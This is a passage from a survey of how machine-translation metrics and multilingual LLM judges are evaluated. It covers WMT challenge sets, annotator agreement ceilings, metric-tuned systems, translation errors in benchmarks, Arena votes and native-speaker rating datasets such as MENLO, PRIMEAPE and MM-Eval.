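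According to Lavie and colleagues, trained metrics also tend to give lower scores to translations into languages with little data, following the pattern in the ratings they learned from. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean different quality in Icelandic and in German. To correct this, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, built a dataset of translations with matching quality across languages and used it to put each metric's scores on a common scale.

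For many languages there is much less evidence. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares METEOR, another overlap metric, with two native speakers' ratings of English sentences that Google Translate had put into Wolof. The correlation was only 0.12. The paper attributes this to features of Wolof such as word order, which can differ from the reference without changing the meaning. But the study had just 50 sentences. Their average rating for meaning was 4.59 out of 5, which left little variation for even a good metric to predict.

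Garland and Berger had no human ratings for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 segments of Northern Sámi text, left half unchanged, and damaged the rest with random punctuation errors, missing words, and stray words in Sámi or the source language. They acknowledge that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. A language model's typical mistakes, such as a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, are harder to spot than random damage.

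### Challenge sets

Ordinary test texts may contain too few examples of a particular mistake to show whether metrics detect it. Since 2022, WMT has therefore invited researchers to build challenge sets, which are collections of examples designed to expose a weakness in metrics. The two translations of the sentence about the postponed meeting could be an example in such a set, and BLEU fails on it.

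In WMT's 2026 procedure, the researchers send in their examples, and the organisers mix them with the main test data. The teams with metrics score everything, and the researchers then get back the scores for their own examples to analyse. The results don't count towards the official ranking.

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built a set of translations, mostly Japanese–Chinese, that covers a wider range of quality than the output of WMT systems. It also includes empty translations and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. People can easily recognise these cases, but a metric's training data may not contain any.

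Together, the 2025 challenge sets showed that metrics could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source and had a systematic gender bias. The metrics' scores were also unstable on very poor or unusual output, and they correlated poorly with human judgments for languages with little data. Good scores for unrelated text matter most for systems tuned to a metric, because these systems can learn to produce whatever fluent text the metric rewards.

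A new part of the 2026 test checks whether metrics can detect when a single translation is free of errors and could be published as it is. Comparisons between translations of the same text don't test this. Garland and Berger had to choose a cut-off score without knowing how annotators would use the new cESA protocol. They preferred a prompt whose accuracy changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt had a higher peak accuracy on the old data.

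### Human annotators among the metrics

When researchers evaluate annotators' scores as if they came from a metric, some metrics can rank above the annotators, as happened with the 2023 English–German ratings. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report a similar pattern for whole systems in *CompactQE*. They prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations and mark errors, and the models agreed with human scores more closely than the annotators agreed with each other.

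Tencent's team compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators who had majored in English. Each annotator scored three translations of each of 217 texts, in both directions between Chinese and English. Translation experts then revised these scores, and the team used the average of the revised scores to decide which translation in each pair was better. TransRubric chose the better one 59.9% of the time and ranked fourth among the eleven. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best reached 61.3%.

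The standard favoured the annotators because it came from their own scores. But each TransRubric score was the average of two models' scores, while each annotator worked alone. With 651 pairs, chance could easily account for the 1.4-point gap between TransRubric and the best annotator. The comparison also covers only one language pair and a metric that Tencent built.

*Hy-MT3* also reports that TransRubric is much more consistent than people. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But this compares repeated scores from one method with scores from ten different people. Consistent scores can also be wrong, because a metric can make the same mistake every time.

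A metric can rank above a human annotator and still have a lot of room for improvement. Suppose each annotator's score is the translation's true quality plus a random error, and the errors of two annotators are unrelated and equally large. If their scores correlate at r, a perfect metric would correlate at √r with either annotator's scores. For English into Japanese, the correlation between annotators at WMT 2025 was 0.28, so a perfect metric would reach √0.28, or about 0.53. A metric that reached 0.40 would rank above the second annotator but still be well below that ceiling.

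Averaging the two annotators' scores would raise the ceiling to 0.66, and more annotators would raise it further. But if annotators share a bias, a metric trained on their ratings can learn it and get a higher score without evaluating translations any better. Detecting this would take annotators who don't share the bias, or a challenge set that tests for it, rather than more annotators with the same bias.

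## System outputs: how they are collected and what multilingual evaluation lacks

The results of a metrics test depend on which outputs it includes. The test needs outputs from many systems, because each system adds pairs to compare, and all the systems must work on the same inputs. The systems should vary in quality, since differences in human scores between nearly equal systems are mostly noise. The inputs should be texts that people wrote in the source language. Translated text tends to keep the grammar and word choice of its original language, an effect called translationese, which makes it easier to translate back into that language. Kreutzer and colleagues recount that such inputs once led to false claims that machines had matched human translators. The outputs must also be public so that other researchers can add new metrics to the test.

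### How WMT collects outputs

For the 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues used very recent texts where they could, so that systems were less likely to have seen them in training. The English texts included opinion pieces from February 2025, posts from the social network Mastodon and an amateur story published that April. For news, speech and social posts, the organisers chose difficult documents. To find them, they ran a newer version of the source-only sentinel, whose ability to spot difficult inputs is useful here, though it is a problem when testing metrics. They kept the documents for which it predicted the worst translations and discarded garbled ones by hand.

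Teams entered 36 of the 60 systems. The organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. They gave every language model the same instruction, with no examples, and asked for a whole document at a time. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, they sent the document again one paragraph at a time. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the documents whole and Llama 3.1 8B only 27%, so the smaller model usually translated paragraphs without the surrounding context.

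Outputs like these are cheap. The listed costs for 14 language models total about $411, including $251 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By contrast, annotating the English–Japanese translations took about 178 hours, based on the reported number of annotations and average time per annotation.

The organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems humans would evaluate. They first took the eight best open systems with at most 20 billion parameters, then filled the remaining places with the best of the rest. Reserving places for small systems probably widened the range of quality. The metrics test had about 20 systems per language pair.

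*In the Blind* (2026) reports 48 systems and 102,060 annotated items in WMT's 2026 release. The systems again range from strong general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 to small open ones such as Qwen 3.5-9b. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), GPT 5.5 ranked near the top and Qwen 3.5-9b near the bottom, but that ranking comes from an automatic metric, not from people.

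Researchers have already reused both years' outputs. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses data from the 2025 test because many systems had translated the same documents. *In the Blind* describes machine-made reference translations that its team built and WMT's annotators judged in 2026 as if they came from a competing system. The release included the texts, so the team could check which of its 14 candidate sets the annotators had seen, and one set matched all 2,292 documents character for character.

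### Systems tuned to metrics

In a metrics test, a translation system tuned to COMET makes COMET look bad, because COMET ranks it above systems that people prefer.

COMET-22 did better in the 2025 test when Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that developers were unlikely to have tuned to metrics. These were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table shows how excluding the other systems changed the soft pairwise accuracy of several metrics.

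| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 | −0.090 |

Trained metrics improved, while overlap formulas and the strongest LLM judges hardly changed. One would expect this if developers had tuned their systems to trained metrics.

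The translation-only sentinel gained the most. Tuned systems may have learned to produce translations that any network trained on WMT ratings scores highly, regardless of the source text. But tuning can't explain why Command R7B, a small LLM judge, lost 0.090. Removing systems also changed the range of quality and the number of close pairs, which may account for some of COMET-22's gain.

The smaller test better shows how a metric handles ordinary systems. The full test is closer to a competition, where some developers tune their systems to metrics. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to compare versions of a system using any metric that was used in its training.

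### How the mix of systems favours adequacy

The choice of systems can also favour one kind of metric even when nobody has tuned anything. Shayegh and colleagues sorted the errors in five sets of MQM ratings from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy errors and fluency errors, then gave every system a separate score for each.

The adequacy and fluency scores ranked between 26% and 33% of system pairs in opposite orders. The full MQM score, which is roughly their sum, agreed with adequacy on 96% of pairs on average and with fluency on 76%. Adequacy had more influence because the systems' average scores varied more in adequacy (variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12). A metric that detects wrong meanings but misses clumsy wording can therefore still rank systems much as MQM does.

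Part of this imbalance is intentional, because annotators and the MQM formula may penalise errors of meaning more heavily. The rest comes from the choice of systems, which may happen to differ a lot in adequacy and little in fluency. To isolate that part, Shayegh and colleagues used the F-statistic:

F = variation between systems' averages / variation among segments within each system

Doubling every adequacy penalty would quadruple both the numerator and the denominator of F, leaving F unchanged. F therefore depends on which systems are tested but not on the scale of the penalties. It averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency.

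To remedy this, they build artificial systems from translations that annotators have already scored. For each segment, they sort the translations by adequacy. The first artificial system gets the most adequate translation of every segment, the second gets the next most adequate, and so on. In this invented example, three real systems have the same average adequacy score, but the artificial ones differ widely.

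| System | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| B | −5 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Artificial 1 | 0 (from A) | 0 (from C) | 0 (from B) | 0 |
| Artificial 2 | −1 (from C) | −1 (from B) | −1 (from A) | −1 |
| Artificial 3 | −5 (from B) | −5 (from A) | −5 (from C) | −5 |

They built a second group the same way from the fluency scores. A test with both groups and none of the real systems was much better balanced, with an F of 93.6 for adequacy and 72.4 for fluency.

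The ranking of metrics changed too. CometKiwi-22 XXL, a large metric that uses no reference, fell from first to seventh of 13 in pairwise accuracy. A version of MetricX that the researchers had trained rose from seventh to third. They attribute the reversal to CometKiwi's stronger leaning towards adequacy.

However, the balanced test didn't hurt every metric of that kind. AdequacyX, which the researchers had trained only on adequacy errors, rose from fourth place to first. They had deliberately kept the heavier penalties for errors of meaning, and when adequacy and fluency scores ranked two systems differently, the full MQM score still matched the adequacy ranking 74% of the time, down from 86%.

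Sorting translations by human scores also sorts them by the annotators' mistakes, so some of the differences between the artificial systems aren't real. Shayegh and colleagues caution that these systems may not represent real ones, and recommend them only for studying this bias.

### What multilingual benchmarks contain

WMT gives every team the same texts and a deadline. Developers of multilingual language models mostly choose their own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed 20 public benchmarks that require models to generate text, four of which test translation. Of the other 16, ten have fewer than 500 prompts per language, and only three consist of material originally written in the languages they test. The table shows some examples.

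| Benchmark | Task | Prompts per language | Languages | Origin of the non-English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Translation | About 1,000 | 200 | Human translation |
| XLSum | Summarising news | 500–11,000 | 45 | BBC articles in each language |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 250 | 10 | Human translation |
| Aya human-annotated | Open-ended questions | 250 | 7 | Volunteers writing in each language |
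| mArenaHard | Open-ended questions | 500 | 23 | Google Translate |
| PolyWrite | Creative writing | About 155 | 240 | ChatGPT prompts put through Google Translate |
| Sea-MTBench | Chat | 58 | 6 | Human translation |

Translating English prompts is the cheapest way to cover many languages, but the translations still reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. An American question about tax returns, translated into Thai, tests a model's Thai grammar more than its ability to answer the questions Thai users are likely to ask.

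Kreutzer and colleagues also examined 14 releases of open multilingual models up to early 2025. Eleven included results on FLORES-200 and eight on MGSM, but no benchmark for chat or open-ended questions appeared in more than three. Releases that used the same benchmark often covered different languages. On FLORES-200, Salamandra's developers tested three of the 35 languages it supports, while Babel's developers tested all 25. Some developers scored FLORES-200 translations with COMET-22, others with chrF or a version of BLEU. The number of worked examples in the MGSM prompt also differed between releases.

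A researcher therefore can't assemble a metrics test by collecting the scores in these reports. They would have to run the models again on shared prompts, and the settings would affect the outcome. For example, Kreutzer and colleagues gave three models the same German multiple-choice questions but varied the wording of the instruction to reply with just a letter. With one wording, Aya Expanse 8B scored 48.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.2%. With another, Aya scored 42.4% and Llama scored 51.1%.

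Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that developers publish their models' outputs along with the exact prompts, evaluation code and scores. The researchers released the material from their own model comparisons.

### Translating the prompts

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether using translated prompts changes the result of a model comparison. They translated the 250 Aya prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish into another language and back. Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered both the original and the round-trip prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer each time. A model's lead is the share of prompts it wins minus the share it loses.

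With the original prompts, Aya led by 0.18 on average. The paper reports that translation raised the lead to 0.32, but its detailed results show a rise that large for only one of the four translators.

| Translator | Quality of prompts, XCOMET | Quality of prompts, chrF | Change in Aya's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.7 | 69.2 | +0.02 |
| Command A | 92.8 | 66.3 | +0.05 |
| NLLB | 90.0 | 59.0 | +0.06 |
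| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.6 | 54.6 | +0.14 |

The average rise is about 0.07. The translator with the largest effect is Aya Expanse 32B, a bigger model from the same family as Aya Expanse 8B, the model that benefited. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse 8B handles awkward prompts better because its training data included translated text. The 32B model's phrasing might also resemble text the 8B model was trained on.

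Poor translation could also explain the pattern, depending on the metric used to measure translation quality. By chrF, Aya's lead grew more with worse translators. By XCOMET, NLLB was slightly worse than Aya Expanse 32B but had less than half the effect on Aya's lead. Four translators are too few to settle the matter. Round-trip translation is also harsher than the translation most benchmark prompts undergo, since it translates each prompt twice.

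### How many prompts a comparison needs

In another experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on the 500 mArenaHard prompts in 23 languages. GPT-4o again chose the better answer. Aya's lead averaged 0.49 and ranged from −0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew. The difference was statistically significant after only a few prompts in Hebrew, but still not after 300 in Chinese.

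The size of the lead explains most of this. If there are no ties, a lead of d over n prompts has a 95% confidence interval that extends on each side by about

1.96 × √( (1 − d²) / n )

A lead of 0.93 over 20 prompts is uncertain by about 0.16, so it is clearly above zero. A lead of 0.10 over 300 prompts is uncertain by 0.11, so the other model might be ahead. On the 58 prompts of Sea-MTBench, a model would need a lead of about 0.25 for the difference to be significant, which means winning more than 62% of the time. For comparison, Kreutzer and colleagues cite research showing that about 1,500 source texts are usually enough to rank even close translation systems.

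Small test sets also weaken meta-evaluation, because they leave the human ranking of the models uncertain.

Statistical significance doesn't protect against a poor choice of settings. The models had generated their answers at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and Kreutzer and colleagues later realised that Qwen did better at lower values. They repeated the comparison in four languages.

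| Language | Aya's lead at temperature 0 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Persian | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Japanese | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.19 |

The winner changed in Japanese and Portuguese when those languages were rechecked. The high temperature probably also contributed to the Hebrew lead of 0.93, though Hebrew was not rechecked. Using more prompts would only have made the original result look more certain.

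### Errors in translated benchmarks

Researchers disagree about how much machine translation harms a benchmark. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) translated four classification datasets into 198 languages. Where human translations also existed, the models scored about the same on both versions. The choice of languages mattered more. Among languages with little training data, results on the few that the original datasets covered overestimated the models' ability by up to 7%, compared with results on the much wider selection. The models were older, and they only had to choose among a few answers, which a model can often do even when a sentence is awkward.

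More recently, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual questions from well-known English benchmarks that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In a Danish science question, "shorter distance" had become "shorter time". In a French ethics question, the answer "wrong" had become "faux", which means factually false rather than morally wrong.

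Four language models marked the translation errors, and the researchers checked whether eight other models answered the affected questions correctly. They controlled for the language, the benchmark, the model being tested, flaws in the English original and whether the same model had solved the question in English. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. Among questions they had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of cases, which implies an overall accuracy loss of about 4 points.

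These results are correlations, and the error marking was imperfect. On 225 segments that professional translators had also annotated, GPT-5.2 agreed best with the translators, with an F1 of 0.55, while the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. But the correlations were in the same direction for all four models' annotations and for those of the metric xCOMET.

Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the eight models would have ranked without translation errors and found almost no change. They conclude that errors mainly lower every model's score. But their statistical model assigns translation errors the same effect on every language model (in log-odds), so the analysis could hardly have shown that errors favour one model over another. In the round-trip experiment, which allowed the effect to differ, translation helped Aya against Gemma.

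In an open-ended task, a translation error can also distort the test of a metric. Suppose an English prompt about shortening a car's stopping distance is mistranslated into Danish as one about stopping time. A model may answer the Danish question correctly, and a Danish annotator who sees only that version will give the answer a high score. A metric that compares the answer with a reference based on the English prompt will give it a low score. This disagreement counts against the metric even though the translation error caused it.

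## Human judgments of multilingual output: what exists and what is missing

For languages other than English, the public data on which answers are better consist of votes from visitors to a chat website, ratings from native speakers who follow written criteria, and pairs of answers that researchers built so that one is known to be better.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can compare language models. A visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer or chooses "tie" or "both bad", and the site reveals the models' names. The operators turn the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. The operators set no criteria for voting, so each visitor decides what makes an answer better.

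The operators publish samples of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) covers 33,000 conversations, 88% of them in English. A release of about 100,000 votes from the summer of 2024 has more than 200 prompts in each of 18 languages other than English. LMArena (2025) added 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half of the votes are for English conversations. By June 2026, Arena had counted more than 82 million votes, about 300 times as many as these three releases contain.

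Kreutzer and colleagues found that in the 2024 release, 27% to 43% of the comparisons in each language ended in a tie. In the six most common languages (English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Russian), the average share of ties rose from 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. This rise is too large to be due to chance, because each of these languages had more than 200 prompts in both years, which puts the sampling error at no more than about 7 points for one language and less for the average. More ties leave fewer comparisons for testing whether a metric picks the better answer.

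One explanation is that the models have become more alike. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that people agree less as the difference in quality between two systems shrinks. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) also reports that native speakers disagreed most when two systems' answers to spoken questions were of similar quality. LMArena's choice of models may add to the effect, because it shows new and top-voted models more often, so strong models are probably paired with each other more often than they would be by chance.

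*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties have little to do with how close two models' ratings are. In 106,000 Arena votes, ties were about equally common whether the ratings were close or far apart. They were slightly rarer, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. The prompt mattered more, as Tang and colleagues found by having GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts as on other prompts, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

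These findings don't rule out the first explanation. Two models with very different ratings can both name the capital of France. As models improve, more prompts become easy for both models in a comparison, so ties could increase even if the rating gaps stayed the same. Tang and colleagues didn't test this, since they didn't analyse the change over time or look at each language separately.

Kreutzer and colleagues also suggest that the voting format is too coarse to record small differences. But in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators had a similar choice between A, B and a tie, and they chose a tie on overall quality only 13.8% of the time. They also had to write a reason for each choice. The format alone therefore doesn't force people into ties, though the models and prompts also differed from Arena's.

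Arena's visitors don't have to justify their votes, and some probably choose "tie" without reading closely. But careless votes should be spread fairly evenly over easy and hard prompts, and they would explain the rise in ties only if voters had become more careless between 2023 and 2024. Most likely, many ties come from two answers that do the job equally well, and others come from answers between which a careful reader would find a difference.

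Even a clear vote leaves out much of what a metric builder needs. If a Brazilian visitor prefers answer A, answer B may have been in European Portuguese, contained a false date or been too long, and the vote doesn't show which. The reason matters because annotators can prefer one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another, as Mikhailov and colleagues found in 10.2% of their comparisons.

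Usually only the person who wrote the prompt judges the two answers, so the votes can't show how well people agree or how high a metric could score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. Researchers therefore can't use the votes to test whether a metric picks the best of several answers to one prompt, as they can with WMT's data.

About 30% of the votes in the 2025 data come from later rounds of a conversation. After each vote, the site brings in two new models, and both continue the conversation from the winning answer, which another model wrote. Including these later rounds lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A metric needs the whole conversation as input to score such answers fairly.

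Arena votes can show whether a judge's choices tend to match visitors' choices, but not whether it can identify fluent Portuguese or false statements.

### Ratings by native speakers

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *METAL*, built a set of 1,000 summaries to test LLM judges. The set covers Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian, Swahili and Turkish. They took 100 BBC articles in each language, had GPT-4 write a good summary and a deliberately bad one for each article, and kept one of the two at random.

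Three trained native speakers judged each summary on five criteria. They scored three of these from 0 to 2: how natural the language was, whether the text had flaws such as repetition, and how well it captured the article. They also marked whether the summary contained harmful content and whether it made claims the article didn't support.

Hada and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. They report values above 0.6 except for unsupported claims in English, at 0.54, but acknowledge that some values are 0 because nearly all the labels were the same. For example, 950 of the 1,000 summaries had no harmful content. Suppose two annotators each flag two summaries out of 100 but choose different ones. They agree on the other 96, but they would agree on about 96 by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.

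The paper's second measure of agreement, the F1 between pairs of annotators, was above 0.75 throughout. But a high F1 is easy to reach when nearly every label is the same. Neither measure shows whether the annotators would agree on which summaries are harmful if there were more harmful summaries.

GPT-4 also had trouble writing bad summaries on purpose. Annotators gave the top score for natural language to 62% of the deliberately bad summaries and 65% of the good ones. The difference was clearer in how well the summaries captured the article, where 39% of the bad ones and 26% of the good ones got the lowest score.

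METAL has no systems to rank, because GPT-4 wrote every summary. It also has only one summary per article, so a metric can do well just by detecting which texts are difficult, as the sentinels did in translation. Hada and colleagues describe an alternative, SEAHORSE, with 96,000 rated summaries from several models. Those models are versions of mT5 and PaLM, both older than ChatGPT.

Several later sets of human judgments cover chat and open-ended questions. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) presents the one with the most languages and compares it with earlier sets, including Pariksha. Mikhailov and colleagues list HelpSteer3-Preference among the sets that include written reasons for the judgments.

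| Set | Languages | Size | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pariksha | 10 Indian languages | 200 prompts | Unsupported claims, task quality, natural language, preference |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 14 | 40,476 pairs | Which answer is better and by how much |
| MENLO | 47 language varieties | 6,423 pairs | Fluency, tone, local tone, local facts |
| PRIMEAPE | 7, including Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba | 2,205 pairs | Relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety, overall quality |

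For MENLO, researchers wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers from each region translated them and filled in local details. One template is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country. At least three people rated each pair of answers, scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Their agreement averaged 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

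Whitehouse and colleagues list an agreement of 0.54 for Pariksha. MENLO's detailed scoring guides and screening of annotators probably explain part of the difference in agreement, but the two datasets also used different tasks and scales.

MENLO is large in total but has only about 137 pairs per language variety, divided among four aspects of quality. If a judge picks the better answer in 60% of one variety's pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%.

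Researchers have started to reuse these sets. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tests a new judge on METAL, MENLO and a third set, MEMERAG. It leaves out MENLO pairs with equal ratings, which reduces the number of pairs from about 6,300 to 5,166. This suggests that native speakers gave equal ratings in roughly 18% of pairs, well below the tie rates on Arena.

In PRIMEAPE, five models answered each instruction and annotators judged all ten pairs of answers, so researchers can test whether a metric can pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. But each language other than English has only 19 or 20 instructions, which the researchers and annotators translated from English.

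In PRIMEAPE, annotators chose a tie in 94.6% of comparisons for safety, 72.4% for truthfulness, 42.7% for relevance and 38.4% for naturalness. A judge that always answered "tie" would therefore agree with people on safety about 95% of the time. The share of ties also varied by language. For naturalness, it was 2.5% in Hindi and 95.1% in French. The French answers may have been equally natural, or the French annotators may have chosen ties more readily. There is no way to tell which from these data, because only one person judged each pair and 15 annotators covered all seven languages.

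These sets have little data for African and South-East Asian languages. METAL has 100 summaries in Swahili, and PRIMEAPE has 200 comparisons in Yoruba, based on 20 instructions. MENLO includes Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, with about 137 pairs each. WMT's multilingual task has also added ratings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* surveys 33 papers that use LLM judges. The only sub-Saharan African languages in those papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and none covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

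Where native speakers have rated individual qualities of a text, their ratings can show which qualities a judge assesses the same way. For instance, a judge might agree closely with native speakers about tone but miss errors about local customs.

### Pairs with a known better answer

Researchers can avoid collecting most new human ratings by building pairs of answers in which one is better by design. A judge passes if it picks the better answer, which random guessing would do half the time. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,981 such pairs in 18 languages.

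| Part | Pairs | Languages | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | A solution that reaches the right result | A solution that reaches a wrong result |
| Language mixing | 1,203 | 7 | A GPT-4o answer that the researchers checked | The same answer with foreign words inserted |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | A refusal written by GPT-4o mini | A harmful answer put through Google Translate |
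| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | A correct answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | An incorrect answer |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | An answer that people had ranked higher | An answer that they had ranked lower |

The labels for reasoning are reliable because each mathematics problem has one correct result. Each pair contains one solution with the right result and one with a wrong result, both picked from a language model's 32 attempts at the same problem. But a judge can choose correctly by solving the problem itself, so this part tests mathematical ability as much as the ability to assess an answer.

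In the safety pairs, Son and colleagues report that the refusals are also more fluent than the translated harmful answers. They argue, correctly, that the labels are still valid because the refusal is better in both safety and fluency, but a judge could choose it for its fluency without recognising any danger. Only the 444 chat pairs, 9% of the total, reflect what people prefer in ordinary conversation, and they come from rankings collected for an earlier project.

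A separate part of MM-Eval covers 122 languages and tests whether a judge treats them equally. It uses reading-comprehension tests with the same content in every language. The worse version of each combines a passage, question and answer choices from different tests, so it makes no sense. The Language Consistency Index (LCI) compares how far apart the judge scores the two versions in each language:

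LCI = average over languages of (score gap in the language / largest score gap in any language)

Suppose a judge gives the good and bad versions average scores of 9 and 1 in English, 8 and 2 in Hindi, and 6 and 4 in Swahili. The gaps are 8, 6 and 2, so the LCI is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67. The index measures consistency, not accuracy, so a judge with a gap of 0.1 in every language would get a perfect 1 even though it barely separated good from bad.

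M-RewardBench covers 23 languages by translating RewardBench, an English benchmark of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. According to Son and colleagues, it uses machine translation and keeps the English labels. It has 2,869 pairs per language, about 20 times as many as MENLO has for each variety. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) takes a similar approach to training data, machine-translating 100,000 scored English examples into Basque and Spanish.

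Son and colleagues object that translation can make the original label wrong. Suppose an English prompt asks for a piece of cutlery that rhymes with "moon", and "spoon" is labeled better than "fork". In German, the prompt asks for a rhyme with "Mond", and the answers become "Löffel" and "Gabel". Neither rhymes, but "Löffel" is still labeled the better answer. Translation can also remove the clumsy wording that made an answer worse, or add errors to the better one.

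The objection is weaker for mathematics, where a wrong result is usually wrong in any language. But both answers still read like translations, so the test doesn't show how a judge handles text that models write directly in German. MM-Eval also uses some translation, for example in its safety pairs.

Son and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of benchmark matters. They had judges choose the best of several answers, then tested whether each benchmark's ranking of the judges predicted how well each judge chose. The ranking from their own benchmark, MM-Eval, predicted this, while rankings from English-only and machine-translated benchmarks showed no significant relationship. This supports MM-Eval's design, but they evaluated only 12 judges and had a stake in the result.

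A judge's failure on constructed pairs is more informative than a pass. If it can't distinguish a right solution from a wrong one in Swahili, it is unfit to grade Swahili mathematics. If it passes, it may still be unable to choose between two decent answers from real models, because the faults in those answers are less obvious than inserted foreign words. Passes and failures on translated pairs are both weaker evidence, since the original label may no longer be correct after translation.

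### Why ratings are scarce

Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each pair took about 12 minutes, which comes to $5 a pair. At that rate, the 2,205 pairs in PRIMEAPE would have cost about $11,000 with one annotator per pair, before review and management. Using three annotators per pair, as METAL did, would triple the cost. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* cites budget as the reason for collecting human judgments in only eight of its 23 languages.

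Companies that can afford ratings don't always release them. In 2023, LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2. None of that data was available to outsiders.

Even with enough money, qualified annotators can be hard to find. After training a model to write more like a native speaker, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta had LLM judges assess it in all 47 language varieties. Human annotators checked only ten higher-resource varieties, for which the team could find qualified native speakers.

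The problem is worst for languages with few trained professionals. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* explains that its team surveyed existing papers instead of running new experiments partly because human experts are hard to find. It also points out that human reference data are scarcest in the languages where LLM judges are weakest. Checking the annotators' work is harder too. PRIMEAPE's annotation lead reviewed the English, French and Spanish judgments, while annotators in Hindi, Norwegian, Urdu and Yoruba reviewed one another's.

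Human ratings also lag behind model releases. Kreutzer and colleagues observed in 2025 that all the leading multilingual models were less than a year old. In July 2026, Arena introduced automatic scores for new models because human votes take time to accumulate. PRIMEAPE came out in November 2026, but its answers come from older models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3.

Answers from older models can still be useful for testing a metric if newer models make similar mistakes. But a metric that detects an older model's obvious grammatical errors may miss a newer model's fluent but false statements, much as older translation metrics failed on neural systems.

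## Language models as judges across languages

A program can check a mathematics answer against an answer key. Translations are harder to check because a sentence can have many good translations. They all keep the meaning of the source, though, so comparing a translation with a reference is still informative. Good answers to a chatbot user who asks for advice about feeling stuck in life could share neither wording nor content. A formula like chrF would give most of them low scores, whichever answer served as the reference.

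Chat also lacks the years of human ratings that translation researchers used to train their metrics, so developers mostly use LLM judges. In the survey by Kreutzer and colleagues, seven of nine benchmarks for chat and open-ended generation use either a judge's score or a win rate (the share of comparisons a model wins), which usually comes from a judge too. The other two use overlap formulas. One, self-BLEU, measures how much a model's outputs resemble one another, which has little to do with their quality.

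Language-model judges are also cheap. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* reports that GPT-6.1 costs $2.95 per 1,000 MENLO items, while PRIMEAPE's human annotators cost about $5 per pair of answers.

### Prompting a judge

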